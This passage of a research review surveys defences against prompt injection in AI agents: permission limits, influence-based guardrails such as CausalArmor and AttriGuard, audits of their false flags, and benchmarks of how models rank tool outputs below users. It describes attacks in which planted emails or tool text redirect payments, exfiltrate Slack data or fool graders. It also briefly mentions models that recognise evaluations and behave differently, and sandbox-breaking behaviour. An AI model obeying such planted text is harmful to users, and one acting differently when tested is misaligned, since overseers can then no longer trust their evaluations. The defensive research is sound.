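A system can limit the damage by reading broad requests narrowly. Under the rules in *MobileGrail* (2026), for example, a user's request to "do what Ella tells you" doesn't by itself authorize a transfer to Ella's account. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to give each sub-agent only the tools and files its part of the task requires. In one example, three sub-agents examined satellite images, survey data and legal documents with narrower permissions and still completed their work. Narrow permissions suit tasks like this, where each part's needs are fairly clear, but they don't help a model choose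 between two plausible readings of a request.

People could write or correct the record themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes that models draft policies and users edit them. It cites a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That may be good enough for a first draft, but the approvals it predicts may not be ones users ought to give, especially if they have stopped reading the prompts.

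An organization can instead set limits that no request can exceed. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), the person responsible for a data source writes its maximum permissions. Whoever builds the agent can narrow these permissions but can't widen them, and the agent can't change them. In tests on simulated business software, the share of runs in which the agent exposed protected data or took a forbidden action fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests it fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, though it completed more tasks both usefully and safely. Limits like these could stop an agent from sending a large payment to a stranger, but they couldn't determine which of two payees named Alice the user meant.

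## The view that actions should be judged by what influenced them

Checking actions against the user's request only works if somebody has correctly recorded what the user wanted, and ordinary requests leave a lot out. Some researchers therefore look at what caused an action instead. However an attacker words a planted instruction, it can't do harm unless it affects what the agent does. If a guardrail could measure how much each piece of text contributed to a proposed action, it could treat the action as suspicious when a tool output contributed more than the user did.

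*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) contrasts this approach with filters that look for suspicious wording. One of the paper's planted instructions imitated a routine company policy and would have made an agent collect a company's Slack messages and send them to an outside website. It got past a filter called PromptArmor because it had none of the usual signs of an attack. But that text was the agent's only reason to send the messages, and a guardrail could detect this without recognizing the wording as suspicious.

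The approach also leaves the agent free to change its plan as it reads, and nobody has to list the permitted recipients in advance.

### Removing each source in turn

A simple way to measure a text's influence is to remove it and see how much less likely the action becomes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this whenever an agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or running code. The support that a text X gives to an action Y is

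support(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

where C is everything the model has read, P is the probability the model gives to the action, and |Y| is the length of the action in tokens. Dividing by the length keeps long tool calls from scoring higher just because they are long.

Suppose an agent has read a planted email and proposes a tool call to pay Mallory, and the model gives this call a probability of 0.6. The probability would be 0.5 without the user's request and 0.001 without the email. Before dividing by length, the request's support is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and the email's is log(0.6/0.001), or about 6.4, so the call depends almost entirely on the email.

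CausalArmor flags a text if

support(X) > support(user's request) − τ

With τ at 0, it flags any outside text that has more support than the user's request. Developers can raise τ to flag more text or lower it to flag less.

When CausalArmor flags text, it has another language model rewrite the text to remove instructions and keep the facts, rather than blocking the action. It also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, since the attacker's goal may already appear there. The agent then chooses its action again. Averaged over the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with this blanking and 1.75% without it.

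Companies often don't reveal the probabilities that their models compute, so CausalArmor uses those of a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. In one test, the attacker could read the conversation and rewrite a shop's database. Attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time against an unprotected agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. When there was no attack, CausalArmor reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 73.6% to 71.0% and made the agent take 38% longer.

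Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the risk. If an agent takes T steps and has M harmful actions available, the probability that it takes any of them is at most

T × M × e^−(β + γ)

Here β measures how strongly the model prefers the authorized action once the planted text is gone, and γ measures how far the cleaned text favours the authorized action over a harmful one. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ equal to 10, the limit is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that the cleaning works, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the cleaned text still favoured the harmful action.

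Removing one text at a time can also miss influence. If two emails contain the same planted instruction, the agent may still obey it when either email is removed, so neither appears to matter much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction across several texts, but they think this is hard to do in ordinary language. They suggest that later systems test groups of texts together.

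### Running the agent a second time

Another way to measure influence is to have the agent choose its next action again under different conditions. An earlier system, MELON, does this without the user's request. If the agent proposes the same tool call, the tool outputs alone must be enough to produce it. *APEX* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, MELON cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.0% to 0.6%, but also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 88.7% to 51.6%.

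AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the tool outputs instead. It argues that a legitimate tool output mostly supplies facts, whereas a planted instruction has to steer the agent. If the guardrail removes the steering and keeps the facts, legitimate actions should stay the same. CausalArmor's test can't make this distinction because it removes the facts along with everything else.

When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard uses a language model to rewrite the tool outputs the agent has received. The model turns anything formatted like a tool call into plain sentences, and turns commands into reports of what the text contains. For example, an order to pay Mallory would become a statement that the text contains such an order. AttriGuard then has the agent choose its next call again, with the same history of actions but the rewritten outputs.

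If the second run produces an identical call, AttriGuard automatically allows the original. If the second run calls the same tool with different values, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't call that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call and warns the agent.

An agent that always works from the rewritten text misses details lost in the rewriting. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, such agents completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% for agents that used AttriGuard.

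None of four standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in the main comparison on AgentDojo, although the agents took about three times as long. He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 tries at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of the cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. MELON failed in 82.0% of the cases with the same Gemini model.

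All the attacks that beat AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website, which could look like a sensible step in the user's task. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, without telling the agent to go there. Since there was no command to remove, the agent made the same call in the second run.

Forged data would probably get past AttriGuard for the same reason. If the forged maintainer's comment from Choi and colleagues' tests were rewritten as a neutral report, it would still contain the false name and the command. The AttriGuard paper by He and colleagues deliberately excludes cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action. Removing these cases, along with attacks that only change what the agent writes, cut the number of attacks in its version of AgentDojo from 944 to 882.

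### Finding the influential text and reading it

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses influence to decide which text to inspect, because detectors often miss a short planted instruction in a long history. It measures influence with attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. AgentWatcher selects the three short passages with the highest average weights for the proposed action and keeps some text around each to avoid cutting an instruction in half.

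A language model acting as a monitor then reads these passages along with the user's task, the proposed action and a set of rules. One rule defines a planted instruction as text meant to divert the agent from the original task. Another exempts harmless instructions that the task requires, such as the steps in a manual the user asked the agent to follow. A text can therefore strongly influence an action without causing AgentWatcher to stop it.

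On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentWatcher cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to at most 1%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it. Each check took about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend reserving them for risky actions. They also tested AgentWatcher on AgentDyn, where tools often return legitimate instructions. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that harmless instructions can be hard to tell from malicious ones.

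### The same action with a different source

In the usual tests of these guardrails, an attack differs from the harmless run in the outside text, the action and whether the user authorized that action, so a high influence score might reflect any of them. Ahad and colleagues published an audit in August 2026 that separates these possibilities.

They first calculated the influence behind 29 privileged actions in 25 ordinary benchmark tasks, with no attacks. When the user had supplied the value an action needed, the user's request had more influence than the tool outputs 75.0% of the time. When the agent had to look the value up, this fell to 16.7%. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 to 94 percentage points. Runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed smaller differences in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

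Kim and colleagues had found that the user's request dominates in harmless runs. These results suggest that this dominance depends on how much detail the user gives.

Ordinary tasks differ in many other ways, so Ahad and colleagues also built 24 matched cases. Six involved bank transfers, and the others involved emails, calendar invitations and adding people to Slack. Each case had two versions, one in which the user supplied the necessary value and one in which a legitimate tool returned the same value, as in the two legitimate transfers to Alice. The user's permission, the final call and its intended effect were the same in both versions.

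CausalArmor's code was not available, so the researchers reconstructed its score from the published formula. The score is how much the user's request supports the action minus how much outside text supports it, so a lower score means the action looks more like an attack. They calculated the scores with Llama 3.3 and with Gemma 3, the model CausalArmor uses.

With Llama, moving the value from the user to the tool reduced the user's support by 0.4313 on average and raised the tool's support by 0.7484. The change in the score was therefore

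−0.4313 − 0.7484 = −1.1797

The action was exactly the same, but the score moved towards "attack" by 1.1797 with Llama and 1.0112 with Gemma. It moved in that direction in all 24 cases with both models. At CausalArmor's basic setting, the shift changed the decision from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and never from "flag" to "allow".

The score was measuring influence correctly. The value that had moved accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma.

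### Harmless lookups and unauthorized actions

The score could still be a good test of authorization if it reacted much more strongly to unauthorized actions than to harmless lookups. To test this, Ahad and colleagues gave the models an unauthorized version of each action, such as a transfer to Mallory, and calculated its score. On average, the unauthorized version's score was more attack-like than that of the authorized action that relied on a tool, by 0.534 with Llama and 0.461 with Gemma, so the score does contain information about attacks.

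However, moving a value from the user to a tool shifted the score more on average than making the action unauthorized. The difference averaged 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. The harmless move had the larger effect in only 14 of 24 cases with Gemma, compared with 23 with Llama. The researchers supplied the unauthorized actions themselves, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would choose such actions.

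Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. The researchers tried every threshold that could change the results. The thresholds that flagged no authorized actions caught at most 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. At the basic setting, the score caught 36 unauthorized actions with Llama and 44 with Gemma, but it also flagged 30 of the 48 authorized actions with Llama and 35 of 48 with Gemma.

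A false flag does less damage in CausalArmor than it would in a system that blocks actions, because CausalArmor cleans the text and lets the agent choose again. In a separate test without attacks, the reconstruction flagged 18 of 26 privileged actions and spent an average of 2.4 seconds on cleaning each time. Ahad and colleagues didn't show that this made any task fail, and Kim and colleagues found only a small loss of completed tasks, so the main drawback may be the delay. But if the score flags both a legitimate account number and a planted instruction, CausalArmor relies on the cleaning model to tell them apart.

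### How the guardrails decide

Ahad and colleagues also ran AgentWatcher and AttriGuard on the 24 matched cases. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorized actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones. When the text contained an instruction conflicting with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged every action, authorized or not.

This isn't exactly a mistake by AgentWatcher's own standard, since its monitor checks whether the influential text contains a planted instruction, and this text did. But the flag cancelled an authorized action that the user still wanted. In the tested setup, a flag also removed earlier tool outputs from the agent's history, including any facts the agent still needed.

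In a separate test on 200 attacked inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 60% to 28%. Wang and colleagues had reported a loss of only two percentage points, but they measured it without attacks. Both results can be true, because AgentWatcher may do little harm without an attack but still let an attacker who can't redirect the agent stop it from finishing its work.

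AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer blocks for unauthorized calls to 14.6 points more, so chance could explain the 10.8-point difference, but the test provides no evidence that AttriGuard blocks unauthorized calls more often. The table shows what happened to the calls.

| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
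|---|---|---|
| Calls tested | 240 | 240 |
| Identical in the second run, so allowed | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

The judging model blocked 85.1% of the unauthorized calls it received and 66.3% of the authorized ones. But it received only 42.1% of all unauthorized calls, compared with 70.4% of all authorized ones, so it blocked 35.8% of all unauthorized calls and 46.7% of all authorized ones. AttriGuard also blocked one call of each kind without sending it to the judging model.

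More than half of the unauthorized calls were never sent to the judging model because the second run had produced exactly the same call. The calls may have matched because the rewriting keeps names and account numbers, including the attacker's, so the agent can still use them. Ahad and colleagues did not establish whether this was the cause.

### What happened after a block

An agent can continue after a guardrail blocks a call, so the number of blocked calls doesn't show what happens to the user in the end. Ahad and colleagues therefore ran 14 ordinary benchmark tasks to the end, with and without AttriGuard. They ran each task with no added text, with text that agreed with the user, and with text that conflicted with the user. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 420 runs.

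These results are much more favourable to AttriGuard. Under conflicting text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. The confidence interval for the reduction is 4.3 to 42.9 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

AttriGuard reduced the number of authorized outcomes when the added text agreed with users' requests, but not when it conflicted with them. The researchers had predicted a larger reduction with conflicting text. With AttriGuard on, the number of runs that achieved the authorized outcome fell from 60 to 52 of 70 with agreeing text and rose from 38 to 47 with conflicting text, although this rise could be due to chance. Without any added text, it fell from 41 to 35, so AttriGuard may still reduce authorized outcomes in everyday use.

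Under conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 calls that would have produced the unauthorized outcome, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized calls, and the agent never achieved the authorized outcome in those runs. In the version tested, a block could also leave some later actions without the usual check.

The live runs are closer than the matched cases to what matters to users. But they covered only 14 tasks and used one fixed conflicting instruction, which nobody had adapted to defeat AttriGuard.

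### When a completed task hides a wrong action

Benchmarks usually report whether an agent completed its task, but an agent can complete a task and still do something the user didn't authorize. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a meeting. The agent invites Mallory by mistake, then adds Alice in a later step. A test that only checks whether Alice is on the guest list would count the task as complete, even though Mallory was also invited.

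The benchmark's task test and the researchers' test of the authorized effect disagreed in 18 of the 420 live runs. In 13 of those runs, the agent passed the task test without preserving the effect the user had authorized. In the other five, it preserved that effect but failed the task test.

Ahad and colleagues looked at this more closely by replaying single decisions, covering 78 combinations of a model and a decision. They stopped each recorded run just before a privileged action and had a model generate that action again. They then carried out the new action, repeated the original later steps and final answer, and tested whether the task was complete.

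In 23 of the 78, the new action or its effect differed from the original, but the task still counted as complete. The model had called the right tool in 22 of these 23, so comparing only tool names would have missed those changes too. The replays repeated the original later steps, which probably made the task easier to pass than in a live run. The comparison was also strict, so some differences may have been harmless changes in wording. The replays therefore show that a task can count as complete even when an action has changed, but they don't show how often this happens with a harmful change.

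### Using influence to decide what to examine

The audit can't measure how often harmless lookups trigger these guardrails in real use, because the researchers constructed its 24 cases. It tested a reconstruction of CausalArmor that let through 3.4% of attacks in its main calibration test, more than ten times the average in Kim and colleagues' own tests. It tested only one version of AttriGuard. The original CausalArmor or a newer AttriGuard might do better. But any score based on removing a text will have trouble distinguishing legitimate lookups from planted instructions, because both make the action depend on the text.

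A planted instruction must influence an action to redirect it, but most influence doesn't come from planted instructions. Low influence should therefore be stronger evidence of a safe action than high influence is of a dangerous one. Even so, a guardrail that measures influence badly can mistake a dangerous action for a safe one. In the AttriGuard test, 138 of the 240 unauthorized calls went ahead because weakening the tool outputs had made no difference to them.

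Later designs use influence more cautiously. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find text that might explain a suspicious action, then leaves the decision to a language model that reads the text. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it may need next. If it calls a tool it hadn't predicted, ActGuard merges nearly identical passages, then removes passages one at a time to see which ones made the agent favour that tool over the expected one. Without the merging, removing one copy of an instruction could have little effect because the other copies would remain.

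An attacker may also keep the expected tool and change only the recipient, so ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for text that resembles the values in the call. The language model compares any matches with the user's request. ActGuard then hides only the passages that the model confirms as malicious, and the agent chooses again. For the transfer to Alice, the search would find the banking tool's record of her account number. The record contains no instruction, so the payment would probably go ahead even if somebody had altered the number.

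*APEX* combines evidence of influence with a record of what the user authorized. The paper distinguishes whether the user authorized an action from whether the user's task allows the agent to use a particular piece of information for it. To test the use of information, APEX plants random markers in parts of tool outputs that a legitimate run would not carry into an action. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used text that the task gave it no reason to use.

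The researchers switched off each part of the system in turn. On a benchmark with attacker-controlled tools, attacks never succeeded against the full system or the version without markers, but they succeeded 57.6% of the time without the authorization check. On a benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, the success rate rose from 0% to 4.2% without the authorization check and to 6.5% without the markers. Evidence of influence therefore added protection only on the second benchmark.

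Neither check helps when the task permits both the action and the information that influenced it. If a user asks an agent to answer an email based on the earlier messages in the thread, and an attacker wrote one of those messages, the attacker can influence the reply without triggering either check.

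## Do trained models keep tool outputs below the user's instructions?

Fixed plans, permission records and influence checks all slow an agent down or prevent it from completing some tasks. They would be hard to justify if the model itself reliably ignored instructions in tool outputs. People who rely on training expect models to learn this as developers train them on more and harder attacks. If they are right, newer models should rarely obey a tool output over the user, even when the planted request is harmless and the attacker can keep trying. People who want enforcement outside the model suspect that models learn to recognize familiar attacks without learning whose instructions to follow. They expect models to score well on published tests but fail when a request looks innocent, its wording is new or the attacker persists.

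### What IH-Benchmark tests

The broadest test of this so far comes from McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*. All three work at HiddenLayer, a security company.

In one test, a user asks for a summary of the latest emails. The model receives a one-line system message, the user's request, a completed call to a mail tool and the emails the tool returned. One email contains an instruction to answer in a particular foreign language. Software identifies the language of the model's reply. The model fails if it follows the email's instruction or if its reply is empty.

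The researchers plant the instruction in an email, a calendar, a file or a web page. They also vary the phrasing of the user's request (two ways), the strength of the system message's warning about tool outputs (three levels) and the presentation of the instruction in the tool output (four ways). The language test alone therefore has 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 versions.

Other tests let the model choose its own tools in a simulated coding project, online shop or health support desk. The researchers put the instruction somewhere the agent has to look to do its job, such as a product description or a support ticket. The simulation keeps a record of the agent's actions, so a ticket the agent closes stays closed.

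In total, 1,824 tests set a tool output against the user. They cover 28 kinds of planted instruction, grouped into six types according to what the instruction interferes with. A model's score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

where each s is the average pass rate across the kinds of instruction in one type. Each type counts equally, although the benchmark has 576 tests of the answer's format and only 48 of forbidden disclosures. The researchers ran every test five times on 32 model configurations, counting the same model with different reasoning settings separately.

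### Large differences between models

On average, the models passed 69.6% of the tests in which a tool output conflicted with the user. In a separate set of 499 tests, the user asked for something the system message ruled out, and the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time. When nothing conflicted, they behaved correctly in 98.3% of cases for the first set and 96.6% for the second, so the conflicts caused most of the failures, rather than a general inability to do the tasks.

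The two sets test partly different requirements, so the gap of 15 percentage points doesn't prove that models give users' instructions less weight than developers'. However, OpenAI's own tests show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content.

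A model can also be good at keeping to the system message but poor at the tool tests. With reasoning turned on, Grok 4.20 kept to the system message 92.7% of the time but passed only 61.2% of the tool tests. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every tool test in every run, but gave in to users in about 7% of the system-message tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 also passed every test involving tool outputs, while Qwen 3 235B passed 5.4%. Closed models averaged 79.3% and models with downloadable weights averaged 55.5%, though Gemma 4 31B, one of the downloadable models, reached 93.0% with reasoning turned on. Newer versions of a model did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.0%, slightly below the two older versions.

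These results partly support the case for training, because some trained models resisted every planted instruction in a large and varied test. They also show that a developer can assume little about a model just because it accepts labelled messages. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are now several generations behind, so the average reflects the range of models in use more than the best ones now available.

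### Harmful requests and harmless ones

The table gives pass rates by type for seven configurations and for all 32 together. "Targets" means the recipients and other values in a tool call.

| | All types | Disclosure | Actions | Targets | User's task | Accuracy | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 97.2% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 87.6% |
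| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 93.0% | 100% | 90.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 87.0% |
| GLM 5 | 71.9% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 65.4% | 56.8% | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 61.2% | 46.7% | 46.2% | 80.1% | 65.5% | 75.8% | 52.8% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 32.6% | 26.7% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 44.9% | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 2.1% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 69.6% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 76.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 49.8% |

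On average, the models were best at resisting instructions to reveal information or take forbidden actions, and worst at resisting instructions to change the answer's format. They refused to close other open support tickets 94.0% of the time, but ignored an instruction to change the answer's language only 45.9% of the time.

An answer in the wrong language is a clear violation even if the user can read it and it does no harm, because the user never gave the email's sender any say over the answer. The principle concerns who decides, so even a trivial decision by the wrong party breaks it.

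Harmless requests are also a better test of whether a model ranks its sources. A model might refuse to leak private data because it has learned that leaking is wrong, whoever asks. It has no such reason to refuse to write in French, so if a tool output tells it to and it keeps to the user's language, it has probably discounted the instruction because of where it came from. For this reason, McCauley and colleagues mostly chose requests that are harmless in themselves, though they can't rule out that safety training helped models resist some of the others.

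GLM 5, for example, seems to judge requests by how harmful they are. It resisted about 90% of the attempts to make it disclose information or take forbidden actions, but let tool outputs change the format in 62% of the tests. An operator who tested it only on data theft would conclude that it ranked its sources well.

The low format scores may have other explanations. Some models may have learned a permissive rule like the one in Guo and colleagues' procedure, which would allow a French summary if the user hadn't named a language. Their developers could correct that by training them on a stricter rule. The test setting may also account for part of the difference between the disclosure and format scores, because the disclosure tests took place in the simulated coding project and health desk, whereas the format tests appear to have used only ready-made conversations.

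Reasoning before answering usually helped. GPT-5.4 passed 81.2% of the tool tests without reasoning and 97.2% with a medium amount. For Grok 4.20, reasoning raised the format score from 3.6% to 52.8% but cut the disclosure score from 87.9% to 46.7%. Turning on reasoning to improve Grok's average would therefore have made the agent much worse at protecting private information.

### Warnings and wording

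A third of the tests had no warning about tool outputs in the system message, a third had a brief one and a third had a detailed one. Average pass rates were 63.4%, 69.3% and 76.2% respectively. The overall rate of 69.6% is therefore higher than it would be without the warnings, which many real products may lack.

How much the warning helped depended on the model. Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 31.0% without a warning to 88.9% with the detailed one. Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level, 31.6%, but reached only 35.2%, so the scores without a warning could not have predicted this difference. Grok could evidently distinguish which instructions came from the tool but didn't treat them differently until the developer instructed it to. Nova either lacked that ability or needed more than the warning to use it.

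Models also did worse when the planted instruction was presented more elaborately. They passed 75.4% of the tests when the instruction simply followed the legitimate content, but 64.0% when the tool output also imitated the end of its own message, acknowledged the real content and asked the model to set its task aside. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely on how text reads to judge who is speaking. Detailed warnings roughly halved the gap, from 14.8 to 7.9 percentage points. Grok again showed the opposite pattern, passing 50.6% of the plainest tests and 77.2% of the most elaborate ones, perhaps because the elaborate ones looked more like attacks.

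Even the user's wording affected the pass rate. Models passed 71.6% of the tests when the user described the result they wanted, and 67.7% when the user named the tool to use. McCauley and colleagues suggest that a clear goal gives the model something to return to after it reads the tool output.

A model could pass many of these tests by refusing to do anything. To check, the researchers sampled 10,000 passes and had a language model judge whether each reply gave the user the information requested. It rated 79.0% as complete and 16.8% as substantially complete, and found that the tested model had not attempted the task in under 1%, so passes in this sample rarely came from abandoning the user's task. The sample left out two kinds of test in which success depends on the agent's actions.

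McCauley and colleagues caution that their categories show where models are weak, not how often such failures happen in practice or how much damage they do. Each test contains a single user request, so the results don't cover long conversations in which old tool outputs accumulate. The tests also exclude tools that somebody has deliberately given authority. Every conflict involves an instruction, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model resists forged data of the kind that Choi and colleagues used.

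### Putting text in the lowest rank

If models really gave tool outputs the least authority, developers could exploit that by presenting any text they distrusted as the result of a tool call that never happened. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* and expected it to work.

They applied it to grading, a common job for language models. In the main task, a model read a mathematics question, the correct answer and a candidate's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. The attacker submitted an answer that solved nothing but was meant to get a passing grade. In one layout, this text was part of the user's message. In another, the grading instructions were in the system message and the candidate's text arrived as a tool output. Other layouts added a warning that the candidate might try to manipulate the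 grade.

For each model and layout, the researchers ran 18 separate searches for an effective attack. In each search, another language model wrote a text and revised it over seven rounds, using its success rate on 20 questions and some of the grader's replies. The researchers then tested the best text on 60 new questions. The table shows how often these attacks got a passing grade.

| Grader | User's message | Tool output | No tool, with warning | Tool output, with warning |
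|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8b | 89% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Presenting the text as a tool output usually made the grader easier to fool. The difference was largest for GPT-5.4. A warning stopped almost all attacks on it when the text was in the user's message, but had no effect when the text was in a tool output.

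The models also scored answers from 1 to 10 and chose the better of two. The three tasks together gave 60 comparisons between layouts with and without the mock tool. The layout with the tool was clearly worse in 29 and clearly better in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. Attacks on the choice between two answers seldom worked, except against the smallest model.

Many of the successful texts claimed that somebody had already checked the answer. Gros and Gleave suggest that models believe such claims more readily from a tool because, in training, tools are usually right. A search engine or a calculator is often more reliable than the user. The label on a tool's message therefore signals both that the model should not follow orders in the text and that the text is probably true. Training a model to ignore a tool's commands may do little to stop an attacker who claims that an answer has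 been checked, because that attack relies only on the model's trust in the tool's facts.

This result doesn't directly contradict the high scores on IH-Benchmark, because a false claim that an answer is correct isn't an instruction to abandon the user's task. But the user asked the grader to compare two answers, and the grader instead adopted the verdict in the candidate's text. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, attack text in a mock tool output succeeded only 1% of the time, but that experiment tested one model and a simple attack that nobody had adapted to the layout.

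The graders mostly ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave gave GPT-5.4-mini a medium amount of reasoning and replayed the attacks on the tool layout, the success rate dropped from 97% to 27%. They didn't search for new attacks against the reasoning version, so an attacker could probably succeed more than 27% of the time. The tools were artificial, and models may behave differently in the software that real agents use.

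### Attackers who can try again

An adaptive test lets the attacker learn from failures, so it gives a better estimate of how well a model would resist a determined opponent than a fixed test does, since a fixed test only measures resistance to existing attacks.

Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on IH-Benchmark's tool tests. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model also withstood 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. Some targets must have been much harder to attack than others, or 200 attempts would nearly always have been enough. The setting probably mattered as well as the number of attempts, since reading a screen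 is very different from reading a labelled tool output.

Later models did far better. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attack attempts on computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time. (A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with it.) In browser tests, attackers succeeded in one of 148 environments, compared with about 80% of environments for Opus 4.6. The next generation performed at roughly the same level. Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on coding and computer-use safety, and reports that it achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), citing the same card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus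 4.8.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar progress, with the model's resistance to planted instructions at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. That cuts the failure rate to about an eighteenth of what it was. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's evaluations for this test, so the attacks may have resembled those Astra saw in training.

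Gray Swan's test of Astra is more independent. Gray Swan took 1,810 attacks from its public attack arena, aimed at outcomes such as data theft and unauthorized payments. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks dated from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them to defeat it. Astra also had safeguards enabled during the test, which makes it hard to say how much of its resistance came from training.

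In another OpenAI test, an agent could use a message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. The user's task did not involve the board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour.

All these figures are for models older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and they may understate how well the newest models resist planted instructions. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents. Its resistance to planted instructions is therefore unlikely to have changed sharply. But OpenAI also found that it had become less resistant to users who tried to persuade it to break its safety rules,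 and adjusted it in response.

Newer models are also harder to test. Thezvi quotes OpenAI as seeing more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes evaluations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. An agent that suspects a test might examine an email more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

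The trend so far suggests that training works better than its critics expected. Single attempts that worked about one time in six against Opus 4.6 worked about one time in 230 against Mythos Preview, and the newer model did better in nearly every comparison the developers published. The critics' prediction that persistent attackers would still succeed has also held up, since 15 tries with old attacks still redirected one of the strongest models in about one scenario in twelve.

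### The missing measurement

To settle the question, researchers would need to test current models with every safeguard outside the model switched off. They would plant instructions in copies of real mailboxes and code projects that the model couldn't easily recognize as a test. The instructions would range from harmless ones, such as switching the reply to another language, to making payments. Attackers whom the developer had never used in training would get hundreds of tries at each task and see the result each time. Every task would have a counterpart in which the user wanted the agent to follow the text, so that a model couldn't do well by ignoring everything it read.

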